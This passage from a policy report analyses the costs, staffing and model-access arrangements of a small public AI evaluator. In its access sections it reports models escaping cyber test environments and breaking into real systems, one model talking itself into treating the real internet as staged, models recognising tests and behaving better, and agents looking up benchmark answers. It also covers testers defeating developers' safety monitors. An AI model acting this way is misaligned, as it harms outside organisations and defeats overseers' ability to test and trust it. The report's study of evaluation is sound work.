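An evaluator can also use outside experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors without enough specialists use subcontractors or work in groups, but warn that this can make it unclear who is responsible and make quality uneven. The US centre did something similar with DualChem, for which Scale AI built the chemistry questions. The centre still needs its own chemist to judge whether such questions measure anything dangerous, and a second in case the first leaves.

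Two or three specialists in each of five fields would make 10 to 15 people, plus the engineers who run the tests and the staff who deal with developers. A centre of about 30 could just manage that, but would have trouble if several people left at once. That size is a rough minimum for keeping expertise in every field, and the centre would still have to choose which models to test thoroughly. If Congress pays for the 25 extra staff, the centre should probably use many of the posts to add second and third specialists in its existing fields before it takes on new ones.

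## What an evaluation costs and what ten million dollars buys

Staff take most of a small evaluator's budget, and what is left has to pay for the tests. The cost of running a set of tests is the product of five numbers:

running cost = models × tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and developers charge by the token. The evaluator must also pay to build the tasks, measure how well people do on them (the human baseline), keep the computers secure and employ its staff. Testing twice as many models doubles the running cost, but a task or a human baseline costs the same whether the evaluator uses it for one model or thirty.

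### From two dollars an attempt to several hundred

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran AI agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or about $1.84 each. Each run used about 115,000 tokens on average, for a total of about 2.5 billion, so the average cost was about $16 per million tokens.

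Prices vary widely around that average. In September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. The cost also depends on the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control software that turn a model into an agent. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) compares two model-scaffold combinations on the same web-browsing benchmark. One cost $1,577 and succeeded on 40% of tasks, while the other cost $171 and succeeded on 42%.

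Setting up the tests can cost as much as running them. Before Kapoor and colleagues wrote shared software for the job, preparing one benchmark could take a person a week. If that person costs $250,000 a year, preparing nine benchmarks would cost about $43,000, slightly more than running the agents cost in total.

Long cyber attacks are much more expensive to test. The UK institute (AISI) has built a cyber range called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. In a 2026 paper from the institute, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on the range, almost 900 times the leaderboard average.

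An agent usually sends its earlier work back to the model at every step, so most of the tokens are input. Suppose that 95% of them are, and that the model costs $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output. An attempt that uses all 100 million tokens then costs

95 × $4 + 5 × $20 = $480.

This is probably too high. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The average is low partly because many runs end before they reach the limit. Doubling the $60 maximum gives less than $120 for 100 million tokens.

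Caching probably explains much of the remaining gap. A company that runs a model can store text the model has already processed and charge less for reading it again. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts cached tokens at roughly a tenth of the ordinary price. If 90% of the input in the example came from the cache, the attempt would cost about $172. But new models can cost more than the ones AISI tested, so $480 is a reasonable figure for cautious planning and $120 for optimistic planning.

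### Paying people to take the test

Cheaper tokens do little to reduce the cost of studies with human participants. The clearest example is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial of 153 novices that tested whether AI helps people do laboratory biology. One group had access to AI models and the other relied on the internet. Both attempted five tasks that together represent a reverse genetics workflow, which a laboratory can use to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

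If everyone attended every session, the participants spent 23,868 hours in the laboratory. Paying them $25 an hour would cost about $600,000. If supervisors, materials and the laboratory cost as much again, the total would be about $1.2 million. These rates are guesses, but with this many hours the total would be large even if the rates were quite different.

A trial of this size still produces imprecise estimates. If about half of each group completed a task, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would be around 16 percentage points. The trial could easily show no clear result even if an AI model raised novices' success rate from 45% to 55%. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, which at the same rates would cost $4.8 million.

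The results also become outdated quickly. The trial used models from mid-2025, and by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had released newer ones. A public evaluator could afford such a trial occasionally, to check whether its cheaper tests predict anything about real laboratory work, but it could not run one for every release. It could also share the cost, as this trial had more than one funder, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by developers.

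Human baselines for computer tasks are cheaper and last longer. METR built RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks, and collected 71 attempts by human experts, each limited to eight hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, their time would cost at most about $85,000. Hugging Face estimates that running an AI agent through the same tasks once costs $140 to $840 in computing. The evaluator pays for the human attempts once and can compare every later model with them until the tasks become too easy.

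### A year on ten million dollars

A centre with a $10 million appropriation and 25 staff, each costing $250,000 including benefits and overheads, would spend $6.25 million on staff and have $3.75 million left. With 30 staff, it would have only $2.5 million left.

If the centre tests thirty models a year on ten cyber ranges, with ten attempts per model at each range, the 3,000 attempts will cost $1.44 million at $480 each. The table also includes a set of shorter tests, one human trial and a remainder for everything else.

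| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 25 people at $250,000 each | $6.25 million |
| Cyber ranges | 30 models, 10 ranges, 10 attempts at $480 | $1.44 million |
| Shorter agent tests | The leaderboard's whole programme, run eight times | $0.32 million |
| One human trial | 153 people at $25 an hour, and as much again for other costs | $1.19 million |
| Everything else | New tasks, secure computers, travel | $0.80 million |

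This is a respectable programme, and it casts doubt on Hugging Face's claim that AI safety institutes now reach the limits of their budgets before those of their technical ability. The article estimates that repeating the leaderboard's tests eight times, to see how reliable the agents are, would cost about $320,000. That is a lot for a university group, but only about 3% of the centre's appropriation.

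The claim becomes much more convincing if token budgets grow. With ten times as many tokens per attempt, the cyber tests would cost $14.4 million, more than the centre's entire appropriation. At the optimistic price of $120 for 100 million tokens, they would cost $3.6 million, leaving $150,000 of the $3.75 million for everything else. The administration's request for $27 million would help. With 50 staff at the same cost per person, the centre would have $14.5 million left, just enough for the larger cyber tests at the cautious price.

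A tenfold increase is plausible. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the latest models score even higher with more than 100 million tokens. It also cites a test in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens rebuilding existing software from scratch.

### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts per range is generous by current standards, since McFadyen and colleagues made five, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a model succeeds three times in ten, its estimated success rate is 30%, with an exact 95% interval from about 7% to 65%. Three or more successes would happen only about one time in forty if the true rate were 7%, and three or fewer would be equally rare if it were 65%.

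Comparing two models is just as difficult. Suppose one model succeeds in three of ten attempts and its successor in six of ten. If the two were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time, so an evaluator who reported that the success rate had doubled could easily be wrong.

Governments are often most interested in a result of zero, because it seems to show that a model cannot do something dangerous. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

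p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The exact bound is 26% for ten failures and 45% for five. A model that failed all ten attempts might therefore still succeed in one attempt out of four, and an attacker can keep trying.

To lower the bound to 1%, the evaluator needs about 300 straight failures. At $480 per attempt, that costs $144,000 for one model on one range, or $43.2 million for thirty models on ten ranges. Even at $120 per attempt, the total would be $10.8 million. A single success, by contrast, proves the model can do the task at least sometimes.

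Averages over many tasks are more precise. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, the margin of error around a 50% score is between about 4 and 10 percentage points. It would be about 4 points if all 500 attempts were independent, and about 10 if the model either always solved or always failed each task, because the repeats would then add no information.

Hugging Face's article cites a customer-service benchmark where an agent solved 60% of tasks in a single run but only 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. If every task were equally hard and the runs independent, the second figure would be 0.6⁸, or less than 2%. So the agent solved some tasks reliably and found others much harder. An evaluator who wants a precise average should therefore usually add new tasks before adding repeats. But answering a question about one particular attack requires repeated attempts at that attack.

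### How small token budgets hide ability

More attempts reduce random error, but they don't correct for a token limit that stops the model too early. If a task takes 30 million tokens and the evaluator allows 10 million, the model will fail every time, and repeating the test will make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer.

McFadyen and colleagues measured the size of this problem. In their main experiment, they gave six models five attempts at each task, under two conditions, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They raised the token limits, let the models submit more than one answer, and had them summarise their earlier work when it grew too long. In one of the conditions, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. The table gives the average gain from raising the token limit above the highest one in common use.

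| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
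| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve tasks. Still, the differences between benchmarks are large enough to matter to an evaluator with a small budget, who could keep the usual limit on HealthBench and lose almost nothing.

In cybersecurity, by contrast, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving on the institute's set of 71 shorter tasks when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. In the institute's earlier tests, models solved about 8% of tasks only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

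Low token limits can also make progress look slower than it is. AISI estimates how long cyber tasks can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. An evaluator that kept the old limit so its results stayed comparable would underestimate the newest models most.

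Other evaluators set tighter limits. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an academic test of cyber attacks, stops each agent after two hours and allows at most 150 steps for breaking into a website and 500 for moving through a network afterwards. These limits make the tests affordable, but The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and a failure after two hours is weak evidence of how a patient attacker would do.

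Mathematics is a more exact example, because a computer can check a formal proof. The research group Epoch AI and the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures by Paul Erdős or in his field that were unsolved in August 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each of five models had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five, but this cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

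The original run also tested a larger budget by accident. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so their software used those of an older model, which were about half as high. Attempts meant to stop at $300 cost up to $572. Astra solved a third problem in that run for $405, but the researchers left it out of the official score. Under the higher limit, the score would have been three out of 68 instead of two.

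Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, at costs of $47, $84, $150, $183, $218 and $271. With a limit of $100, it would probably have solved it in only two of the six, and the evaluator would have reported a success rate of 33% instead of 100%. The comparison isn't exact, because the model could see its remaining budget and might have worked differently with a smaller one.

However, spending more had sharply diminishing returns. Adamczewski and Bloom made 172 attempts at 56 other problems without solving any. The cost per problem solved was roughly $10,000 in the original run and at least $44,000 across all attempts. A small evaluator could reasonably decide that the last few solutions were not worth the price.

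But a developer may decide differently, or have a better model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. A score measured under a fixed limit can therefore soon stop describing the best that AI can do. OpenAI may have used a stronger model as well as more computing, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from spending.

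A low spending limit can still be the right choice. A test with a $10 limit is useful for assessing the threat from a petty criminal with little money, but assessing the threat from a hostile government calls for a higher limit, such as $10,000. Readers can avoid applying a result to the wrong threat only if the evaluator publishes the limit along with the score.

### Cheaper tokens, dearer tests

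Two opposite trends affect the evaluator's costs. Gundlach and colleagues combined prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with results on science, mathematics and programming benchmarks. The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of about five to ten a year, while the cost of running the best available model on those benchmarks rose by a factor of three to eighteen a year.

Both can be true because each new record takes many more tokens. If the price of a token falls to a tenth but the next record needs a hundred times as many tokens, its cost rises tenfold. Across all models, the cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose.

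The estimate for the best models is uncertain because it rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. But even its lower end is a serious problem for a flat budget. If the cost of the cyber tests in the example tripled, it would reach $4.3 million the following year, more than the centre has left after paying its staff.

Falling prices help the evaluator somewhat, because it can cheaply check whether a new model has reached a level already known to be dangerous. If an attack costs $480 in tokens today, and cyber tasks follow the same trend as the benchmarks, it will cost $48 to $96 a year from now. Falling prices are also a good reason to run some expensive tests. A criminal group may be able to afford next year an attack that only a rich organisation can afford now, and an evaluator that has already found it can warn defenders in time.

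### The shortage of long tasks

Even unlimited tokens are of little use if the model finds every task easy. The longest task in AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks takes a person 12 hours. The newest models succeed on the longest tasks almost every time, even when capped at 2.5 million tokens, so the set can no longer show the limit of their ability. METR has the same problem with its software tasks, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) it calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set.

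Longer tasks are useful because they take experts many hours to complete, which also makes them expensive. Suppose an evaluator has five experts complete each task and pays each of them $150 an hour. A 20-hour task would cost $15,000, and a 160-hour task, about a month's work, would cost $120,000. Ten of the month-long tasks would cost $1.2 million before any model had attempted them. Few experts can spare a month.

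Running costs also grow with the length of the task. AISI finds that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. At the cautious price, a billion-token attempt costs $4,800. Ten attempts by each of thirty models would cost $1.44 million for a single task, the same as for all ten ranges in the example.

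Unsolved problems are one way around the shortage, because they are hard by definition and need no human baseline. But someone still has to choose them and work out how to check the answers. Epoch AI says the main cost of its separate collection of open mathematical problems is paying mathematicians. It sells access to the programs that check solutions, and so far OpenAI is the only buyer. A government that paid for such work could keep the problems independent of the companies whose models they test.

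### Getting more from each dollar

The simplest way to save money is to run a few attempts first and use the results to decide which models get more. The centre in the example could give each of its thirty models two attempts on each range, then give the five strongest another eight. This would cut the number of attempts from 3,000 to 1,000 and the cost from $1.44 million to $480,000.

Such adaptive sampling can miss a dangerous model. A model that succeeds 30% of the time on a range has a 49% chance of failing its first two attempts. The evaluator can reduce this risk by choosing models for further testing by how many steps of the attack they completed. It should also fix the rule in advance, because stopping when the results look interesting makes the usual confidence intervals too narrow.

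Leaving out uninformative tasks saves much less on agent evaluations than on tests with simple questions and answers. For the simple tests, Hugging Face's article reports that costs can be cut by a factor of 100 to 200 with almost the same ranking of models. For agents, one method keeps only the tasks that past agents solved between 30% and 70% of the time, which cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5. This method suits a buyer who wants to rank products, but it suits a safety evaluator poorly because it drops tasks that no model has solved, and the first success on such a task may be the most important result of the year.

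An evaluator can also get results for many budgets from one set of runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) sets a dollar limit on each run, using Inspect, the UK institute's free software. Inspect records spending throughout, so the researchers can work out how often the agent would have succeeded under any lower limit. The agents aren't told the limit, so they have no reason to hurry or save effort as they approach it.

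When the success rate is still rising at the highest limit tested, the evaluator might extrapolate. In cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. The institute is developing ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Such forecasts can fail badly if the model is about to plateau or find a new approach, so they are better for deciding which expensive runs to make than for replacing them.

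Evaluators can save money by reusing existing tasks instead of building new ones, and by using published results instead of running the tasks again. Hugging Face argues that companies, academics and auditors often pay for nearly the same test because nobody publishes the detailed records. Reused tasks become less reliable, though, because later models may train on published solutions, and an agent with internet access can look them up. Kapoor and colleagues found agents searching for a benchmark online instead of doing the task.

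They caught this by having a language model read the agents' records. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 60 working years to get through 2.5 billion tokens. Much of that text is probably repetition, but reading even a tenth of it would take six years. The automated review also found agents using the wrong credit card to book flights, and a leak of test data that made one set of results worthless. A reviewing model can miss things, so staff still need to read a sample of the records.

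Finally, developers can give the evaluator free use of their models, usually as credits. In the example, this would save up to $1.76 million on the cyber and shorter agent tests, or about 18% of the appropriation. If token budgets grew tenfold, credits for the cyber tests alone would be worth more than Congress gives the centre in a year, but accepting them would make the centre more dependent on the companies it tests. Credits would not cover staff, human trials or new tasks, which together make up most of the budget.

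## Model access and the developers' consent

Developers give public evaluators credits, which save them money, and access to models before release, which no public budget could buy. The UK institute's way of working depends on this early access, which had recently been under threat when Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote about it in November 2026. How much an evaluator can learn also depends on what the developer supplies along with the model, and for how long.

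### From the public interface to the weights

Once a developer releases a model, anyone with an account can test it through the public interface. Such a test shows what a customer, or a criminal posing as one, can get from the product. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that it is a poor measure of the model's full ability, because safeguards block some answers and usage limits can prevent the evaluator from making enough attempts for a reliable estimate. The test also comes too late to influence the release.

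An evaluator with an early version of a model can report a fault before any customer encounters it, but the model's refusals still make its abilities hard to measure. If the model refuses 90 of 100 questions about making a toxin and answers the other ten correctly, it may be able to answer only those ten, or all 100. A version with reduced safeguards would attempt far more of the questions, so its score would better estimate how much help an attacker could get if the safeguards failed.

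Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often hide the full text from customers. An evaluator who can read it can sometimes tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it decided not to help.

Internal documents help the evaluator notice what the tests missed. A biologist can use a list of the dangerous topics in the training data to decide which questions to ask, and the company's own test records may contain a higher score that the evaluator failed to reproduce. Companies can also share much less. OpenAI, for example, assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which is useful, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a four-level scale, partly by how much the auditor relies on the company's word, and put the best current practice at the lowest level. An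 auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible.

The deepest access is to the model's weights, or parameters. A developer can grant a small part of this access through an interface that shows how likely the model is to choose each possible next token. An evaluator can then calculate the probability of a particular reply by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If a dangerous reply is five tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.2, the probability of the reply is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. An evaluator who could only collect replies would need more than 9,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Calculating probabilities this way helps less with long tasks, because a model can complete them in so many ways.

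With full access, an evaluator can also train the model further to draw out hidden abilities, or inspect and alter its internal activity while it runs. Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting these methods can uncover dangerous capabilities that ordinary questioning misses. Full access also carries the greatest risk of theft, though a developer can reduce it by keeping the weights on its own servers or having evaluators work on site. Charnock and colleagues suggest ordinary queries may be enough after a minor update, while full access is appropriate for models far more capable than their predecessors.

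### What the agreements provide

The US centre signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. They covered access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as not legally binding. The centre has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST.

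The American agreements also support testing in classified settings, where a government has an advantage over most private evaluators. A weapons scientist can't enter a secret design on a company's ordinary servers to see whether the model would improve it, but may be able to do so on a classified network. Officials can then learn whether the model would help someone who already knows more than is in the textbooks. But nobody without a security clearance can check the result.

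DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises the UK institute "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. Google DeepMind (2025) also said it would share proprietary data and ideas and work with the institute on ways to monitor models' reasoning. The memorandum runs for 36 months and is voluntary and not legally binding. Neither it nor NIST's announcements set a minimum testing period or a penalty for withholding a model.

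Most of what is known about access in practice comes from two accounts that developers published on the same day, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The table combines them with the official announcements.

| Access | US centre | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | Agreements with five developers | Voluntary agreements with major developers |
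| Safeguards reduced or removed | Frequently | Yes, from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Visible reasoning | Not mentioned | The reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors |
| Internal documents | Anthropic's safeguard designs and known weaknesses | The same from Anthropic, and OpenAI's guidance on biological misuse |
| Weights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The UK institute could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors, the models that check conversations for signs of misuse, and so find weaknesses more efficiently. OpenAI also switched off some protections during the tests, so that the institute could examine parts of the system separately, and suspended the system that bans suspicious accounts. A real attacker would have none of this help, so the institute's successes show that weaknesses existed but not how long an attacker would have needed to find them.

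Anthropic gave both governments' testers a similar advantage by showing them the scores from the classifiers it uses to detect misuse. It concluded that deeper access led testers to find more sophisticated vulnerabilities. Anthropic was judging its own programme, but it had little reason to exaggerate how many weaknesses outsiders had found.

### A week to test a model

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that developers often allow much less. In 2025, external evaluators had a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK institute and Apollo Research were among those testing Sonnet 4.5.

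According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat a failed run. They have to rely on existing tests, which often reveal only the obvious weaknesses.

Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo was concerned that the model might have recognised them as tests. With more time, Apollo might have been able to build tests that were harder to recognise.

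Some studies would take longer than even the code's 20 business days. The laboratory trial with 153 novices ran for eight weeks, twice that long. A government that wants this kind of evidence before a release has to use an older model and guess how much better the new one is.

Longer windows can also delay a release and take up the developer's staff time, and the developer may keep changing the model, so the version it releases may differ from the one tested. A small evaluator might also struggle to use the extra time. Testing 30 models a year for 20 working days each would take 600 working days, so the team would have to test more than two models at once all year. At a week each, it could test them one after another and have about 100 working days left.

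Work that continues between releases avoids part of this problem because it gives testers time to check repairs. A one-week test can find a weakness but leaves little time for this. From May to August 2025, the UK institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards while OpenAI prepared and released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI repaired weaknesses as the institute found them, then the institute tested again. By the end, an attack that defeated the whole system required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while the testers developed it.

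### How access can end

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic was checking whether anything similar had happened in its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. The runs used test environments from a private partner, Irregular, that were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access.

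The halt was hard to fault, since more tests could have harmed more outsiders. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, the 3,000 cyber attempts a year in the earlier example would have about a 12% chance of causing at least one break-in. This estimate is rough, because four of the six runs hit the same organisation and the true risk depends almost entirely on how well the evaluator isolates its tests.

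Anthropic had resumed external cyber testing by 31 August, so the interruption lasted at most 39 days. Reuters reported that the company described it as lasting "several weeks". That is several times as long as the window for Sonnet 4, so an evaluator could have missed a model's whole pre-release period. Anthropic did not name the evaluators affected, but it had paused all external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, which presumably included any by the two governments.

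The tests resumed on new terms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Evaluators should by default disconnect the test environment from the internet, check that it is sealed before each evaluation, and have the model look for ways out under close supervision. They should also tell the model which targets are in scope, confirm that the task is solvable, and monitor every run so they can stop it. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to decide whether it can reliably detect and halt a run that goes wrong.

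These are sensible precautions, and the UK institute had its own reason to take them. In August it reported that Claude Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access, took unauthorised actions online during one of its cyber tests. But the precautions require engineers and computing that a team of 30 may not be able to spare. A developer also wrote them, and a public evaluator that disagreed with a precaution would have little bargaining power.

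An evaluator can also lose access because of a foreign government's decision. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. The Cabinet Office said the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release a week earlier. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get access to new models from either company.

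The White House seems to have caused this. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites a Bloomberg report that the administration had told both companies to withhold their models until American authorities judged them secure. This fits an earlier executive order. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the order provides for companies to voluntarily give the US government a preview of certain models before any other trusted partner sees them. A classified threshold determines which models qualify.

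According to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not list all the models and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

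Of the two bodies, only the British institute lost access, although its regular budget is several times the American centre's. More money would not have helped, because all the models in question came from American companies.

### Models that need no permission

Once an evaluator has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw it. The evaluator can examine the model's internal activity, train it further and take as long as necessary. The evaluator can also test exactly the same version a year later, whereas a developer may retire or change a model it runs on its own servers. The main costs are computing, which the evaluator has to pay for without credits from the developer, and the engineers to run a very large model.

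The UK's AI Security Institute has used this freedom to compare open-weight models with closed ones. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. An evaluator that lost all its agreements with developers could still study abilities close to the frontier through open-weight models, and could buy ordinary access to closed models after their release.

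But an evaluator that relied on open-weight models would lose the chance to act early. When a developer publishes a model's weights without sharing them first, the evaluator receives them at the same time as any attacker does. If it finds a serious danger a week later, it can still warn defenders, but the developer cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Tests of open-weight models also provide poor evidence about the safeguards on closed products, since anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave the safeguards out.

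### When the model recognises the test

A test of a model's behavior works only if the model acts as it would outside the test. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that a model's awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% in an OpenAI training experiment.

If a model can recognise tests, the effect on the results could be small or very large. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of cases, but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it is equally likely to recognise every case, the evaluator will see misbehaviour in 9.8% of cases when the model recognises 2% of them, and in 7.9% when it recognises 20.6%. But the tests that tempt the model to misbehave may be the easiest to recognise, because they look contrived. If the model recognises all of those, the evaluator will see no misbehaviour.

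An evaluator who sees only a model's answers can't tell whether it behaves well in general or only because it is being observed. The model's reasoning may show which. In Anthropic's July incidents, by contrast, models mistook the real internet for a simulation. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that one of its planned actions would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that its surroundings were staged. Someone who saw only its actions could not have known this.

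Although Anthropic had the models' reasoning, it had not determined how far the models knew what they were doing. It was rerunning the incidents with details of the environment changed and inspecting the models' internal activity. An outside evaluator can rerun incidents only if it can keep using the same model, and can inspect internal activity only with access close to the weights. Anthropic was also planning an independent review by METR, which would have all the transcripts and be able to run the models involved.

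Models' written reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained models on their written reasoning in some runs, which it tries to avoid because this may teach a model to hide its real thinking. An outside evaluator could hardly discover such an accident on its own, so it needs the training records to judge how far to trust a model's reasoning.

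Evaluators therefore increasingly need information from near the top of the scale, but the published accounts of what the two governments receive describe no access to the weights. Rost argues that deeper access would help with this problem but might not solve it. Using it would also require specialists in the internal workings of models, whom a small team may not have.

### What developers gain

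*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few companies. Whether a company volunteers for a test or pays for one, it controls the terms. The argument concerns evaluators in general, but much of it applies to public bodies that, unlike the EU's AI Office, cannot compel access. Brundage and colleagues similarly note that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of tests that use confidential information. An evaluator that expects to need access to a company's next model has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company over the current one, even if nobody there makes a threat.

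The reply is that developers need the evaluators too. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The US centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers defeated them. Both companies got this work without recruiting the testers, who also brought national security knowledge that is hard to hire.

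OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems and for a stronger US centre. The company also has a commercial reason to ask for this, because it wants a single national system and several states have already passed their own laws. The request may still be sincere, and a company that expects to benefit from federal testing is more likely to keep cooperating.

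This mutual interest is strongest when the evaluator finds a fault that engineers can repair quickly. The developer gets a safer product and some good publicity, and the launch goes ahead. The interest is much weaker when the evaluator finds a model too dangerous to release, since the developer then stands to lose months of revenue. Nearly all the public examples of successful cooperation involve repairs, so they are weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a finding that its model should not be released.

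A developer's interest in testing does not always decide whether an institute gets access. Anthropic praised the UK institute's work in September 2025 but left it out of the tests of Mythos 5.1 a year later. If the reports about the White House are right, neither Anthropic nor the institute was free to choose.

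## What the US centre has produced on about ten million dollars a year

On 5 May 2026, NIST put the US centre's total at more than 40 evaluations. By then, Congress had funded the centre for about 31 months at up to $10 million a year, or roughly $26 million in all. That is about $650,000 per evaluation, not counting the modernisation money. The average evaluation probably cost much less, because the centre also writes guidance and does research.

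The total is hard to interpret because NIST did not list the evaluations or explain what it counts as one. Rerunning a few standard tests on an updated model and spending a month attacking a new one might each count as one evaluation. By that date the centre had published three reports on Chinese models, covering five in all, and some joint work with the UK institute from when the centre was called the US AI Safety Institute. Outsiders therefore cannot check most of the 40 evaluations.

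Two more reports on Chinese models came out in July, although Transformer wrote that the administration had stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June. The table summarises all five. The lags for GLM-5.2 are calculated from the release dates of the American models the centre judged most similar.

| Chinese model | Report published | Compared with | Tests | Lag behind US models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
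| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 19 benchmarks | Not given in months |
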